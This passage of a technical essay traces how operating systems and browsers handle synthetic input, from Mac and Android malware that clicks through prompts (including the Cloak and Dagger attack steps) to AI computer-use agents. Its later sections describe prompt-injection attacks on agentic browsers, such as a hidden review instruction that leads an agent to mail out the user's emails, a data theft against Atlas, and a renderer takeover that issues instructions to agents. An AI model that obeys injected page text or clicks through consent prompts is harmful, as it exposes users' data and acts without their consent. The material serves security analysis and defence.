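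### Which flaws Apple fixed

Apple has described its fixes for only two of these five problems. The evidence for the others comes from Wardle and from press reports.

| Problem | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Clicks on keychain prompts, 2015 | Apple disabled synthetic clicks for these windows |
| Clicks through Mouse Keys, 2017 | Apple made the keychain prompt require the user's password |
| Two presses that became a click, 2018 | No CVE number; Mojave blocked unauthorised events in general |
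| Privacy prompts without protection, 2018 | Mojave blocked unauthorised events in general |
| Altered copies of exempted applications, 2019 | Apple confirmed that it had received the report; Wardle later called the flaw mitigated |

The Hacker News wrote in 2019 that Apple had patched Wardle's 2018 flaw within a few weeks of its disclosure. This may refer to Mojave, which came out the month after Wardle's talk. It is less clear whether people who stayed on High Sierra ever received a fix.

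The evidence that Apple addressed the 2019 flaw is a line in Wardle's slides for a later talk, which describe the bug as "already mitigated" and leave its CVE number blank. The line is probably accurate, since Wardle had no obvious reason to flatter Apple, but it doesn't show whether Apple corrected the signature check, shortened the list or did something else.

### The permissions a program needs in 2026

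macOS now divides control over input and other applications among several permissions. An Apple support engineer who signs as Quinn set out the first three below in *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post* (2026), and the fourth appears in Apple's guide for administrators.

| Permission | What it allows | Where the user finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Post Event | Sending key presses and clicks into the system's event stream | Accessibility |
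| Listen Event | Monitoring input throughout the system | Input Monitoring |
| Accessibility | Controlling other applications and examining what their windows contain | Accessibility |
| Apple Events | Sending commands to another application, as AppleScript does | Automation |

Quinn concedes that having two of these permissions under one heading is confusing. The developer who asked the question was making a clipboard manager, a program that remembers what the user has copied. It needed to press Command+V for the user, which requires only Post Event. But users saw a request for Accessibility. Apple's App Store reviewers apparently saw the same thing, and they rejected the program twice for using accessibility features for another purpose.

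The Accessibility permission is much broader than Post Event. It lets an app both post events and listen to them, as an Apple reply in *How to make app appear in Input Monitoring permissions list* confirms. Post Event works inside the App Sandbox, the restricted environment that the App Store requires, whereas Accessibility doesn't. Apple has the narrow permission that Daniel wanted for Chrome extensions, but users can't easily tell it from the broad one in the settings.

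Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* advises users to grant access only to applications they know and trust, and warns that these applications also gain access to the user's contacts, calendar and other information. The advice also applies to the desktop agents that now request this permission.

### macOS 27 gives the decision back to the user

Until recently, a company's administrator could grant the Accessibility permission on employees' Macs by installing a configuration profile, and the employees saw no prompt. Apple's documentation, which Quinn quotes in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, states that such profiles can no longer grant the permission in macOS 27, released in September 2026.

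In its place, Apple offers companies a single prompt for each application, which shows the company's name and its reason for wanting the permissions. Employees can choose "Allow" or "Not Now". Security software makers objected that employees could now decline a tool their employer requires, and that a background service has no window from which to request permissions. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, Quinn replied, "We really want the user to be in control here."

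In the same discussion, some testers found that late test versions ignored the old profiles, while others found that the profiles still worked but that the user could switch the permission off. Apple also renamed the setting "Device Control and Data Access" during testing. One developer's program had the Accessibility permission but still triggered another prompt when it tried to monitor input, until the developer added Post Event to the profile. A tester in *AppSettings DDM is not working as expected to enable the accessibility permission* reported that Apple's new method granted Accessibility without Post Event. macOS 27 may therefore be separating two permissions that used to be granted together, although some of this could have been a fault in the test versions. After the release, administrators were still asking about the new prompts in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5*, a discussion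 that dmccluskey (2026) started.

### Can a program with permission answer the next prompt?

Suppose a user has allowed a program to post events, and the program then requests the camera. macOS shows a prompt, and the program posts a click on "Allow". High Sierra's protected windows would have rejected the click because of its process number. Mojave's general block doesn't stop it, since the user has authorised the program to post events.

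Such a click evidently worked in Mojave. Wardle's altered copy of VLC could answer prompts with only an exemption that let it post events. Wardle told SecurityWeek that the system would "always allow synthetic clicks" from applications on the list. Apple had moved the check from the window to the program, which protected every prompt against unauthorised programs but left the privacy prompts open to authorised ones.

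It is uncertain whether consent prompts in macOS 27 refuse synthetic clicks. Apple defines Post Event as permission to send events "to the system event stream" and mentions no exception for these prompts. The user guide warns that a program with Accessibility permission also gains access to contacts and calendars. That could be because the program can click through the prompts for them, but the warning would make sense equally well if Apple had in mind only a program that reads other applications' windows. Apple may well have added an undocumented refusal, as it did not advertise the process check in High Sierra either.

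The answer also matters to administrators. Apple's profiles let a company deny an application access to the camera or microphone, but only the user can grant it. If an application with Post Event can click on the camera prompt, a company that grants Post Event also enables the application to make that choice for the user. To check any given version of macOS, a tester could authorise a harmless program to post events, have it request the camera, and see whether its click on "Allow" has any effect. Until someone publishes such a test for macOS 27, it is safer to assume that a program with this permission can grant itself others, except where the prompt requires a password.

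## Android and Wayland restrict who may inject input, 2012 to 2026

Android malware with permission to click has for years approved further permissions for itself. It is unclear whether a program can do the same on macOS. On Android, only the operating system has the general right to inject input, but the user can grant much the same power to any app that offers an accessibility service. Wayland, the Linux display system first released in stable form in 2012, doesn't give programs the right to inject input, so they have to request it through a separate service.

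### Android reserves injection for the system

Android's permission for injecting input, INJECT_EVENTS, is a signature permission, which Android grants only to software signed with the same key as the operating system. An app cannot get it by asking the user. According to Pradhan's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*, the system holds this permission, as does the shell, the command line that developers can reach from a connected computer. A developer can therefore simulate a tap on the phone's screen by typing a command on a laptop.

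Before Pradhan's change, any app could call the injection function, but the event had to land in one of the app's own windows. Pradhan tested the change by confirming that an app could no longer inject navigation gestures, the swipes that take a user back or to the home screen. Automated tests still work if the shell starts them, because they inherit the shell's right to inject input. One of Android's testing tools can inject only into the tested app's windows, while another can inject into any window on the phone, including the system's.

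Google has since added a narrower permission for programs that create a virtual keyboard. It lets them send key presses to any window. According to its description in the copy of Android's source code hosted by e Foundation, this permission is also not for third-party apps.

### Accessibility services are the exception

Any developer can write an app with an accessibility service, but the user has to switch the service on in the settings and confirm a warning. The app can then read most of the text in other apps' windows and operate their controls. It can find a button in the window's structure and tell Android to click it, which runs the button's function without any touch event. It can also send a gesture, such as a tap or swipe at certain coordinates, which reaches the window as a touch.

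*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) reported that 24 of the 4,455 most popular apps on the Play Store had an accessibility service. None of the 24 was purely for people with disabilities. Most were security apps, such as password managers and antivirus programs.

Malware uses the same interface to answer prompts. The malware Zen clicks through system prompts to create new Google accounts, according to *Input Injection*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Y-Security's *T1516 Input Injection*, a copy of the MITRE entry, describes how the banking malware TrickMo makes itself the phone's default text messaging app and clicks through pop-ups before the user has time to react.

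### Three taps in Cloak and Dagger

A user might notice a prompt that answers itself. Fratantonio and colleagues hid the prompts by combining an accessibility service with a second permission, which lets an app draw over other apps. Their attack on Android 6.0.1 went like this:

1. The user installs the malicious app from the Play Store, and Android grants it the drawing permission without asking.
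2. The app opens the system settings and covers them with a fake tutorial. The user taps "Start Tutorial", "Next" and "OK". Each tap goes through a hole in the cover to a real control underneath, and together they select the app's accessibility service, switch it on and confirm the warning.
3. The app plays a 20-second video over the whole screen. Behind the video, its service allows installation from outside the Play Store, opens a second malicious app's installer and clicks "Install".
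4. The service switches on every permission for the second app, makes it a device administrator and closes the windows it used.

Android had protections against step 2, but the attack exploited one of them. When a user taps outside an app's overlay, Android can notify the app but replaces the coordinates with (0,0) so that the app can't learn where the tap landed. Since the tutorial had only one hole at a time, the app could infer from (0,0) that the user had tapped in the hole, and move on to the next page.

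The other protection was an "obscured" flag, which Android set on a tap that had passed through another app's window. The "OK" button could reject a tap with this flag. Android checked only the spot that the user tapped, so a malicious app could avoid the flag by leaving a hole in its window over part of the button. Fratantonio and colleagues argue that a stricter check would also have failed, because a user who can see the whole "OK" button still can't see what it approves if the text around it is hidden.

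The permission switches in step 4 also checked the flag. But Android never set it on clicks from an accessibility service, so the service could press the switches behind a full-screen video. X11 has a similar gap because XTEST input lacks its mark for synthetic input.

An app could use the obscured flag to record typing. It placed invisible overlays on the keys of the on-screen keyboard, stacked in a known order and numbered from 0 at the bottom to 42 at the top. When the user tapped the key under overlay *i*, Android notified all 43 overlays but set the flag only for overlays 0 to *i* − 1, which were below the tapped one. Exactly *i* notices therefore had the flag, so the app could count them to identify the key. This attack needed only the drawing permission.

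The service could also enter a stolen PIN, unlock the phone and operate other apps while the screen stayed off. Wardle's Mac malware similarly dimmed the display before it clicked. As far as the researchers knew, a service couldn't inject swipes at the time, so it couldn't unlock a phone locked with a pattern.

Fratantonio and colleagues tried the attack on 20 people at a research institution. Each participant used the tutorial app once with the attack and once without, in random order. None of them noticed a difference related to the attack. They then logged in to Facebook twice with a test account, and one of those times the app covered the login fields with copies and stole the password. Eighteen noticed nothing. The other two saw graphical glitches caused by bugs in the prototype, but didn't suspect an attack. Even after the researchers told participants that the app was malicious and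 handed them the phone, nobody worked out what had happened.

Twenty people is a small sample. If one user in eight would notice such an attack, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the 20 did. But the participants had an easier task than most victims would, since they could compare the attack with a harmless run and the researchers asked them directly about differences.

### Google limits what services can reach

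Google has since made accessibility services harder to enable. Android 13, released in 2022, introduced restricted settings, which block the switch for an app's accessibility service if the user installed the app from a downloaded file. The user can lift the restriction on the app's information page. This doesn't stop malware in the Play Store. Fratantonio and colleagues had submitted an app to the store that requested both permissions and contained undisguised code for downloading and running other programs, and it was available within hours.

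Apps can also protect their own windows. *Cloak and Dagger* proposed a flag that developers could set on a sensitive button or text field, and Android now has a similar one called accessibilityDataSensitive. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) presents it as a defence in Android 16, but Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2023) lists the method for setting it as an addition in Android 14. When the flag is on, an accessibility service can read or operate that part of the window only if its app declares itself an accessibility tool. Apps that reject obscured taps get this protection automatically.

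An accessibility service can still tap a button that is hidden from it by sending the tap to the button's location. Norman's *Stop non-tool A11yServices from injecting gestures onto sensitive views* closes this gap by having Android add 0x800 to the flags of every gesture from an accessibility service, and also 0x1000 if the service is a declared tool. A sensitive button accepts a tap from a screen reader, which has both values (0x1800), and ignores one from an automation app, which has only 0x800. The change is behind a feature flag, so a phone may contain the code without applying it.

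This refusal depends on whether an app declares itself an accessibility tool. Google Play rejects apps that do so falsely, according to Manuel and Clifford, and the malware scanner Play Protect blocks them on users' phones. Malware that gets past both would have the same access as a screen reader.

In 2026 Google also tested a stricter rule for people who switch on Advanced Protection, an optional mode with tighter security. Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) reports that Android prevents these users from enabling any accessibility service that isn't an accessibility tool, and switches off any that are already running. The rule took effect in the second beta of Android 17. According to The Hacker News' *Android Accessibility API Security* (2026), only screen readers, Braille programs and tools for switch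 or voice input count as accessibility tools. Password managers, automation apps and assistants do not, so an AI agent that operates a phone through the accessibility interface would lose access too.

The evidence from *Cloak and Dagger* supports the rule better than it supports adding another warning, because the three taps had already taken the user past one. The rule disadvantages people who rely on the excluded apps. heise's *Android 17* cites Bitwarden, a password manager that uses an accessibility service to find input fields in forms. Companies have a less drastic option, because Android lets an administrator list the apps that may offer accessibility services on employees' phones.

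### Wayland programs have to ask

Under X11, a client could send an event to another client's window or fake a key press through XTEST. Wayland's core protocol has no request for either. According to libei's *README.md*, "there is no emulated input in Wayland". The compositor sends each program only the input for its own windows, and a program usually can't find out which other window has focus.

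On-screen keyboards and remote desktop software still needed a way to type into other programs. Peter Hutterer, who works on input for Linux desktops, proposed libei in 2020 as a common method to replace the separate interfaces of each desktop. Since 2023 it has worked together with the remote desktop *portal*, a service through which applications request access to parts of the desktop. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* documents the steps:

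1. The program creates a session with the portal.
2. It selects the types of device it wants to imitate: a keyboard, a pointer, a touchscreen or all of them.
3. It starts the session. The portal normally shows a consent prompt in which the user chooses what to allow, and then tells the program which devices the user selected.
4. The program requests a connection to the compositor. The portal opens it, hands it over and takes no further part.
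5. The compositor offers the program virtual devices of the permitted types, and the program sends its key presses and clicks through them.

Each program that uses libei has its own virtual devices, so the compositor can distinguish its input from hardware input and from other programs' input. The compositor can pause these devices while the screen is locked, discard their events, or show a warning in the taskbar while they are active. In one example from *RFC* (Hutterer, 2020), the compositor blocks synthetic input while a password prompt is open. In another, it accepts input from a software security key only while such a prompt is open. libei makes these controls possible, but each compositor's developers decide whether to use them.

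The compositor can identify the connection an event came through, but it may not be able to identify the program behind that connection. The system can check the identity of a program in a Flatpak sandbox. Outside a sandbox, any information about the sender is unreliable, as the proposal in the *RFC* thread acknowledges.

This matters for older programs, which run on Wayland through an X server called Xwayland. When one of them uses XTEST, Xwayland can ask the portal for permission and pass the events on through libei. Hutterer points out in *libei integrations in the XDG RemoteDesktop and InputCapture portals* that a 20-year-old program can use the portal this way without changes, and that the user can refuse. Redondo explains that on the KDE desktop, Xwayland keeps a separate session for each X program and reuses it if a later program has a matching command line, so xdotool doesn't cause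 a prompt every time it runs. Once the user has approved xdotool, another program could presumably inject input without a new prompt by running xdotool itself.

### Repeated prompts and remembered answers

*Plans for Wayland permission dialogs* (Bolton, 2025) describes the drawbacks of asking for permission every time. Bolton's company makes Synergy, which lets one keyboard and mouse control several computers. While working on it, Bolton sometimes saw the portal's prompts hundreds of times a day and had to reach for another keyboard to click "Accept". Bolton admits that he or she often accepted them without checking which application had requested permission.

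In frustration, Bolton wrote a small tool that accepts the prompts automatically. He asked people not to use it because it makes their computers less secure. Software can therefore answer at least some of these prompts, the same problem Apple had with its keychain prompts in 2011.

The portal now lets a program request a lasting permission. The user's approval can end with the session, last while the application is running, or remain until the user revokes it. If the approval outlasts the session, the portal gives the program a single-use restore token and replaces it each time the program reconnects. This reduces the number of prompts that users learn to dismiss. But an attacker who later takes over the program can inject input without a new prompt.

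### uinput is below the portal

A Linux program can avoid the portal by using uinput, the kernel's interface for virtual devices. The program does not use libei, so the compositor has no session to pause and no record of which program sent the input. According to libei's documentation, uinput devices work even on a text console, where no compositor is running.

Protection at this level depends on the permissions of a single file, /dev/uinput. If an administrator gives an ordinary user account access to that file, every program running under the account can inject input without a prompt, and Wayland does not prevent this.

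### What the receiving program can still tell

Once a program has permission, Android and Wayland differ in what they reveal to the program that receives the input.

| How software creates the input | Who can do it | Can the system tell? | What the receiving program can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, INJECT_EVENTS | The system and the shell | Yes | The device number is −1, as it is for many on-screen keyboards |
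| Android, gesture from an accessibility service | A service the user has enabled | Yes | The event has a mark, but Google leaves it out of the public interface |
| Android, click performed by an accessibility service | A service the user has enabled | Yes | There is no touch event to check |
| Wayland, libei | A program the user has approved | Yes | Nothing |
| Linux, uinput | A program with write access to /dev/uinput | Hardly | Nothing reliable |

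Android keeps the most information. Vishniakou's *Set FLAG_IS_ACCESSIBILITY_EVENT for events injected from accessibility* introduced the 0x800 flag to help apps distinguish synthetic events from hardware events. The flag also covers hardware events that an accessibility service has altered, which are hard to classify on macOS. *Add verifyInputEvent api to InputDispatcher* adds a function that checks whether an event came from the system's input dispatcher, and Vishniakou included the flag among the details it verifies. On Windows, by contrast, malware with its own hook could clear the injected flag before another program read it.

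The *EI Protocol documentation* for libei states that a Wayland compositor can distinguish emulated events from others, but that to Wayland clients "they are indistinguishable from real devices". A browser on Wayland therefore can't distinguish a mouse click from one sent by a remote desktop program, even if its developers wanted to pass that information on to websites. For the same reason, an application can't block someone for typing with an on-screen keyboard connected through libei.

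An Android developer can mark a view, such as a payment button, as sensitive, and Android then discards taps on it from services that aren't accessibility tools. This protects the application without it having to learn where each event came from. libei gives applications no way to make an equivalent request. A compositor can block synthetic input to a password prompt it recognises, such as its own, but a banking program has no standard way to ask for the same protection.

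## AI agents make every action synthetic, 2024 to 2026

A computer-use agent clicks because the user has asked it to, whereas malware on the Mac and on Android had to trick the system or the user before its clicks took effect. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer. The model receives a screenshot and returns an instruction, such as to click at certain coordinates, and a separate program carries it out. How that program produces the click determines what the operating system and the web page can detect.

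### Six ways for an agent to click

The entries marked "inferred" follow from how these systems handle other synthetic input, not from a test with an agent.

| How the agent clicks | What the operating system can observe | What a web page can observe |
|---|---|---|
| A desktop agent injects input into the operating system | Windows flags the input, macOS records which process sent it, and a Wayland compositor recognises the agent's virtual mouse if the agent uses libei | A trusted click that activates the page |
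| A browser extension uses Chrome's debugger interface | No input event (inferred) | A trusted click that activates the page, possibly with odd screen coordinates (inferred) |
| A browser extension runs script in the page | No input event (inferred) | A click with isTrusted set to false and no user activation |
| An agent built into the browser creates the click there | No input event (inferred) | A trusted click that activates the page (inferred from Chromium's code) |
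| An agent works in a remote virtual machine | Nothing on the user's own computer; inside the virtual machine, the same as for whichever method the agent uses there (inferred) | The same as for that method, plus the network address of a data centre (inferred) |
| A phone agent uses an Android accessibility service | A gesture that Android has marked, or a click without any touch event | A trusted tap or click without Android's mark (inferred) |

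When an extension or a built-in agent clicks, the event begins inside the browser, so Windows can't flag it as injected and macOS can't check its sender. Chrome's agent therefore doesn't need the Post Event permission on a Mac, and can click on a bank's website even if the user has refused that permission to every program.

Web pages can reliably recognise synthetic clicks only when an extension's script dispatches them. These clicks are also the least useful to an agent, because they can't open popups and many sites ignore them. A developer who wants an agent to work on most sites will therefore choose another method, even with no wish to hide the agent.

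An agent that runs on a remote virtual machine puts that machine at risk instead of the user's computer. Google's agent Gemini Spark can use either the Chrome on the user's computer or a remote browser. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, in the local browser the agent can access every site the user is signed in to. In the remote browser it stops when a site asks it to sign in, so the user has to take over. The remote browser presumably has no connection to the user's camera either, so clicking "Allow" there would expose much less. Anthropic's first demonstration also ran in a separate Linux environment. It clicked with xdotool, which normally uses XTEST, so programs in that environment received input that was not marked as synthetic.

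On an Android phone, an independent developer's agent has to use an accessibility service, and the system marks the service's gestures. An agent that the manufacturer builds into the system could hold the INJECT_EVENTS permission instead, and its taps would then lack that mark (inferred).

### How Chrome's own agent clicks

Google calls the agent in Chrome "auto browse". The code that carries out its clicks is part of Chromium, so anyone can follow a click through it:

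1. The model chooses a target, which is either an element of the page or a point on it.
2. Chrome's main process checks that a chosen point lies inside the page. It also compares the frame now at that point with the frame the model last observed there. If an advertisement from another site has moved under the point in the meantime, the click fails. This check is in the part of the agent code that Chromium (2025) runs in the main process.
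3. The main process signals that an action is about to happen, then tells the renderer to carry it out.
4. The renderer looks up the target. In the click code of Chromium (2025), it stops here if the target is a disabled button or form field.
5. The renderer moves the pointer to the target, presses the mouse button, waits and releases it. According to Chromium's *click dispatcher* (2025), if something cancels the click between the press and the release, the renderer releases the button at once so that the page doesn't treat it as still held down.

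For an agent's click, the renderer builds the mouse events itself, whereas for a debugger click, the main process builds the event and forwards it.

Chromium's *tool_utils.cc* (2025), from version 139, contains an early form of the last step. It creates a mouse press with no modifier flags, copies it to make the release, and passes both to HandleInputEvent, the renderer's normal input function. Because kFromDebugger is one of the modifier flags, the click doesn't have it, and the code adds no other sign that an agent made the click. Chrome's own event therefore contains less information about its origin than a debugger click does.

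isTrusted should be true for these clicks, because the browser dispatches them in the same way as clicks from a mouse. This is an inference. Chromium (2025) tests ordinary agent clicks by having a page log the events it receives, and expects a mouse movement, a press, a release and a click in that order. These tests don't read isTrusted. A false value would be surprising, though, since Chrome's agent would then fail on every site that ignores untrusted clicks.

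The evidence on user activation is more direct. Chromium's developers evidently decided that an agent's click should count as the user's, since they wrote a test for it. The test has the agent click on a blank page and then checks that the browser has registered a user interaction, which a comment in the code describes as notification of a "user gesture". The main process normally detects a click when forwarding it to the renderer, so it would miss a click that starts in the renderer. The signal in step 3 appears to make up for this, and Chromium's *actor features* (2025) lists that signal among the options that are on by default.

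Their decision does not cover everything the agent does. When the agent opens a web address directly, without clicking a link, another default option withholds the user gesture, but only in an older version of that code.

A page could still have recognised the agent in version 139 by small faults in its clicks. Suppose the browser window is in the top left corner of the screen, the page begins 90 pixels down, and the agent clicks a button at (400, 300) within the page. A mouse click on that button would have the screen position (400, 390), and a click from the debugger would probably have (400, 300). The code for the agent's clicks leaves the screen position unset, with a note to find a way to set it, so the page probably receives (0, 0).

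The code also gave the release a timestamp 50 milliseconds after the press but sent it immediately, so a page that compared the timestamp with its own clock might have found a release from slightly in the future. A comment in the code mentioned a plan to delay the release "to simulate natural click", and the newer code does wait. One test sets the delay to 200 milliseconds and checks that the release comes at least that long after the press. Developers fix flaws like these, so a website can't build a lasting check on them.

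### Chrome records who controls the tab

Chrome doesn't mark an agent's clicks, but it does track when its agent is working. Chromium's *actor task* (2025) gives each task a state and requires that either the agent or the user has control at all times until the task ends. The agent has control while it is acting or considering its next step, and normally while it is waiting for an answer from the user. While it waits, the user can reply in the agent's panel but can't operate the page. When the user takes over, Chrome pauses the task and rejects any further action from the agent.

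This record works like a mark on the whole tab. It is more reliable than a mark on an event because Chrome creates the agent's input itself and doesn't have to distinguish it from other input. The standard event object doesn't contain the record, so a page can't use it. The proposals for agent labels, discussed below, would change that.

A test in Chromium's *execution engine browsertest* (2025) shows how Chrome uses the record. While the agent has control, a link to a blocked site fails. The test then pauses the task, as if the user had taken over, and the same link opens. In that part of the test, a script clicks the link by calling click(), which produces an untrusted event. Chrome still opens the link because the rule depends on who controls the tab at that moment, not on where the click came from.

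It also means these restrictions apply only to Chrome's own agent. If a desktop agent operates Chrome with SendInput, Chrome has no record of a task and treats all the input as the user's.

### A popup, then a request for the camera

Suppose a support website has a "Start call" button. Its click handler calls window.open() to open the call in a separate window, and the page in that window requests camera access. A user asks Chrome's agent to get help with an order, and the agent clicks the button.

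1. The press activates the page, so the popup blocker has no reason to stop the new window (inferred).
2. Chrome nevertheless doesn't open one. While its agent is acting, Chrome overrides attempts to create a new tab and loads the address in the current tab. One of Chromium's tests has the agent click a button whose script opens a window, and confirms that the existing page navigates instead.
3. The call page, now in the same tab, requests the camera. Chromium keeps such requests in a queue and shows one prompt at a time, though it can combine the camera and the microphone in a single prompt.
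4. The agent can't click "Allow" (inferred).

According to a comment, step 2 was the solution "for now" because the agent's code couldn't yet handle several tabs. Chromium's *click tool request* (2025) already has an option for clicks that need to open a new page, so Chrome may later allow some popups.

The agent can't click "Allow" because Chrome draws the prompt as part of its own interface, while the agent's click starts in the renderer and can only reach the page. The prompt usually overlaps the top of the page, so a click aimed at "Allow" would land on whatever part of the page is underneath.

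The agent may be unable to detect a permission prompt. According to a comment in Chromium's main-process code, the model can't tell when a page crashes because its screenshot leaves out Chrome's error page. If the screenshot also leaves out permission prompts, it shows the model only a call page that has stopped responding. The user then has to notice the prompt and answer it. If somebody closes the tab first, Chrome records the request as ignored.

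This protection disappears if the user has already allowed the site to use the camera on every visit, because Chrome then shows no prompt and the agent's click can turn on the camera directly. The user gave that permission for calls they would start themselves, and is not asked whether it also covers calls an agent starts.

A desktop agent on Windows gets further on the same website. It injects its click with SendInput, Chrome receives what looks like a mouse click, and the popup opens in a new window. The camera prompt appears on the screen, so it is also in the agent's screenshot. The agent can then click "Allow", and Chrome accepts the answer.

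A desktop agent still cannot answer some prompts, such as the administrator prompt on Windows' secure desktop. macOS shows a separate prompt for Chrome's access to the camera, and an agent with the Post Event permission may be able to answer it too.

An extension that uses the debugger interface clicks from inside the browser, as Chrome's agent does. Neither can click the browser's own prompts, because the browser draws them outside the page, although browser makers did not design the prompts with agents in mind. Agents that click from outside the browser do not have this limit.

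### Prompts and dialogs during a task

Chrome has rules for several things an agent's click can trigger. The rules below come from Chromium's tests and default settings and from Google's guide. Google can change many of the settings without releasing a new version of Chrome, so a user's copy may behave differently.

| What the agent's action would lead to | What Chrome does |
|---|---|
| A popup or new tab | Loads the address in the current tab |
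| A link that opens another program, such as an email link | Blocks it |
| A site's request to save directly to a file on the computer | Blocks the file dialog |
| A download that needs a "Save as" dialog | Leaves the dialog to the user |
| A visit to a site on a list of sensitive sites | Asks the user first |
| Signing in with a saved password | Asks the user first |
| Sending a message or submitting a form | The agent is supposed to ask the user first |
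| Paying, accepting terms of service or creating an account | The agent may ask the user to do this step |
| A request for the camera | Google's guide mentions no rule |

A person who picks a file in the save dialog also gives the site permission to change it because, according to the test, a "save file dialog implicitly grants write access". *User-Driven Access Control* also treats a specific act as consent. This principle fails if an agent performs the act, so Chrome withholds the dialog during the agent's turn. When the test ends the agent's task and requests the file again, the site gets access.

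Camera prompts raise the same problem, but Chrome most likely shows its ordinary prompt and leaves the decision to the user. This inference rests on Chromium's tests for this part of the agent, which cover file dialogs and links to other programs but not the camera, and on the queue of permission requests, which existed before the agent did. Chrome might still suppress camera prompts too, or pause the task until the user answers.

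Chrome enforces some of the rules, and the model enforces others. 9to5Google quotes Google as calling the check for sensitive sites "deterministic", meaning that Chrome compares the address with a list and gets the same result every time. A prompt injection therefore can't make the model skip the check. For purchases and messages, the agent "will try to pause", but the model first has to recognise that a step is sensitive, and prompt injection can affect that judgement.

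Google's guide calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" and tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. Monitoring takes effort because Chrome's agent can work in a tab that the user isn't looking at. In one of Chromium's tests, it clicks two buttons in a background tab. Wardle's Mac malware had to dim the screen to hide its clicks, but an agent doesn't have to hide anything, because users delegate tasks so that they can do something else.

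Other companies set their own limits on their agents. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, asks for permission before it switches to the mode in which it can act. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension, keeps its agent away from some sensitive sites, such as banks. These limits don't determine what should happen when a website asks the browser for access to a camera, a location or a file during a task. The next section covers who answers the agent's own requests.

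### Refuse the input or permit all of it

Suppose a user asks an agent to read reviews of a vacuum cleaner. One review contains hidden instructions to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. The agent opens the user's mail, fills in the stranger's address and clicks "Send". *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls this kind of attack the primary new threat to all browsers with agents.

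If the user had asked the agent to forward the emails, the agent would have made the same clicks, so no check on where the input came from can distinguish requested forwarding from unrequested forwarding.

If a mail program refused all synthetic input, it would stop the stolen emails but also every email the user wanted the agent to send. It would also shut out people who type by eye control. And it would work only against desktop agents, because a website can't tell that a click generated inside the browser is synthetic.

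The alternative is a permission to inject input, and the existing ones are broad. A Mac user who grants Post Event to an agent allows all its future clicks, in any program that doesn't add its own check. Enabling an Android accessibility service has much the same effect, and Wayland's portal limits only the type of device the agent can imitate. Users also grant the permission before the agent has read anything, so they can't account for instructions it may later read on a malicious page.

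Operating systems could not easily offer narrower controls. When a program injects a click, the system receives coordinates and a button number, but it generally has no record of whether those coordinates fall on "Send" or "Cancel". A browser can do so more easily because it tracks which site a page comes from and can intervene when a click leads to a download, a new site or a file dialog. Chrome's rules work this way, controlling what a click causes without restricting the click itself.

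Such rules cover only the consequences that somebody thought of in advance. "Send" in a web mail program is just a button, and its effect takes place on a server. Limiting the agent to certain sites would help, and Google says it restricts the agent to sites and actions relevant to the task. But in the vacuum cleaner example, this would stop the attack only if Chrome classified the user's mail as irrelevant. Chromium has options to ask the user, or to check in another way, before the agent goes to a new site, but both are off by default. The prompt for sensitive sites is on by default.

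### What a manipulated agent can do with the user's authority

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested what an attacker could gain from a manipulated agent. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading or operating another in the same browser, so a malicious page can't read the user's bank account in the next tab. An agent that reads and clicks on both sites can carry information between them.

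The researchers examined seven products on a Mac in January and February 2026. All seven worked with pages as the signed-in user would see them, although Atlas first needed a setting for this when its agent was in control. Four could also enter text for the user:

| Product | Enters text when the user asks | Reads embedded frames from other sites | Obeys a page when told to follow its instructions |
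|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes, except passwords | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo AI, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The last column reports a mild test. The researchers told the agent to do what the page said and did not try to write a clever injection. Three of the four agents that could act refused, which the researchers attribute to the models' training. They warn that a better attack might succeed.

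The researchers demonstrated a complete data theft against Atlas. A malicious page contained a frame from another site, along with instructions to include the frame's contents in a summary and type the summary into a form. The form then submitted itself, sending the text to the attacker's site. The attack also worked in reverse, letting a malicious frame (an advertisement, for example) steal data from the page around it. The user had allowed the agent both to read pages and to type into forms. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include an end-to-end prompt injection.

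An attacker could also use the agent to act on another site, for example by filling in and submitting a form where the user is signed in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that this is possible with all four of the products that can act, if a prompt injection succeeds. To the other site, this would look like an ordinary visit from its customer, with the customer's session and probably trusted clicks. Claude for Chrome can also run script inside a page, even in frames from other sites. The researchers showed this by asking it to run the script, but they did not have a working injection that made it do so.

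The results show that in four products the protection between websites was only as strong as the model's resistance to manipulation. They are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed, and some of these products have changed since.

In *Site Isolation is Dead* (2026), Lee, Keum and colleagues described a way to misuse an agent without manipulating the model. They studied two open-source browsers with agents, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions: Nanobrowser, Sider, Eko, Magical, WebPilot, HARPA AI and Bardeen. Sider had six million users. In all nine products, a protected background process handles the user's instructions, and separate renderers display web pages. The process and the renderers exchange messages because the agent needs to read the pages.

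The attack begins when the agent visits the attacker's page:

1. The page exploits a memory error in the browser to take over its own renderer.
2. The renderer sends the background process a message that contains an instruction from the attacker.
3. The background process doesn't check whether the message came from the panel where the user types, and treats it as the user's instruction.
4. The agent carries it out on any site that the user can access.

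All nine products were vulnerable. In one demonstration, the attacker obtained a paper that the victim had submitted to a conference website, and sent deceptive emails in the victim's name.

The first step is demanding but not unrealistic. Lee and colleagues counted about six new memory errors a month in Chrome from 2023 to 2025, and at least one flaw every two months that let an attacker run code in a renderer. Normally such a flaw gives the attacker only the page they already control, because Chrome keeps each site in its own process, but the agent removes that limit. The researchers chose open-source browsers whose design they could inspect, so the study doesn't show whether Chrome's own agent or Atlas has the same weakness.

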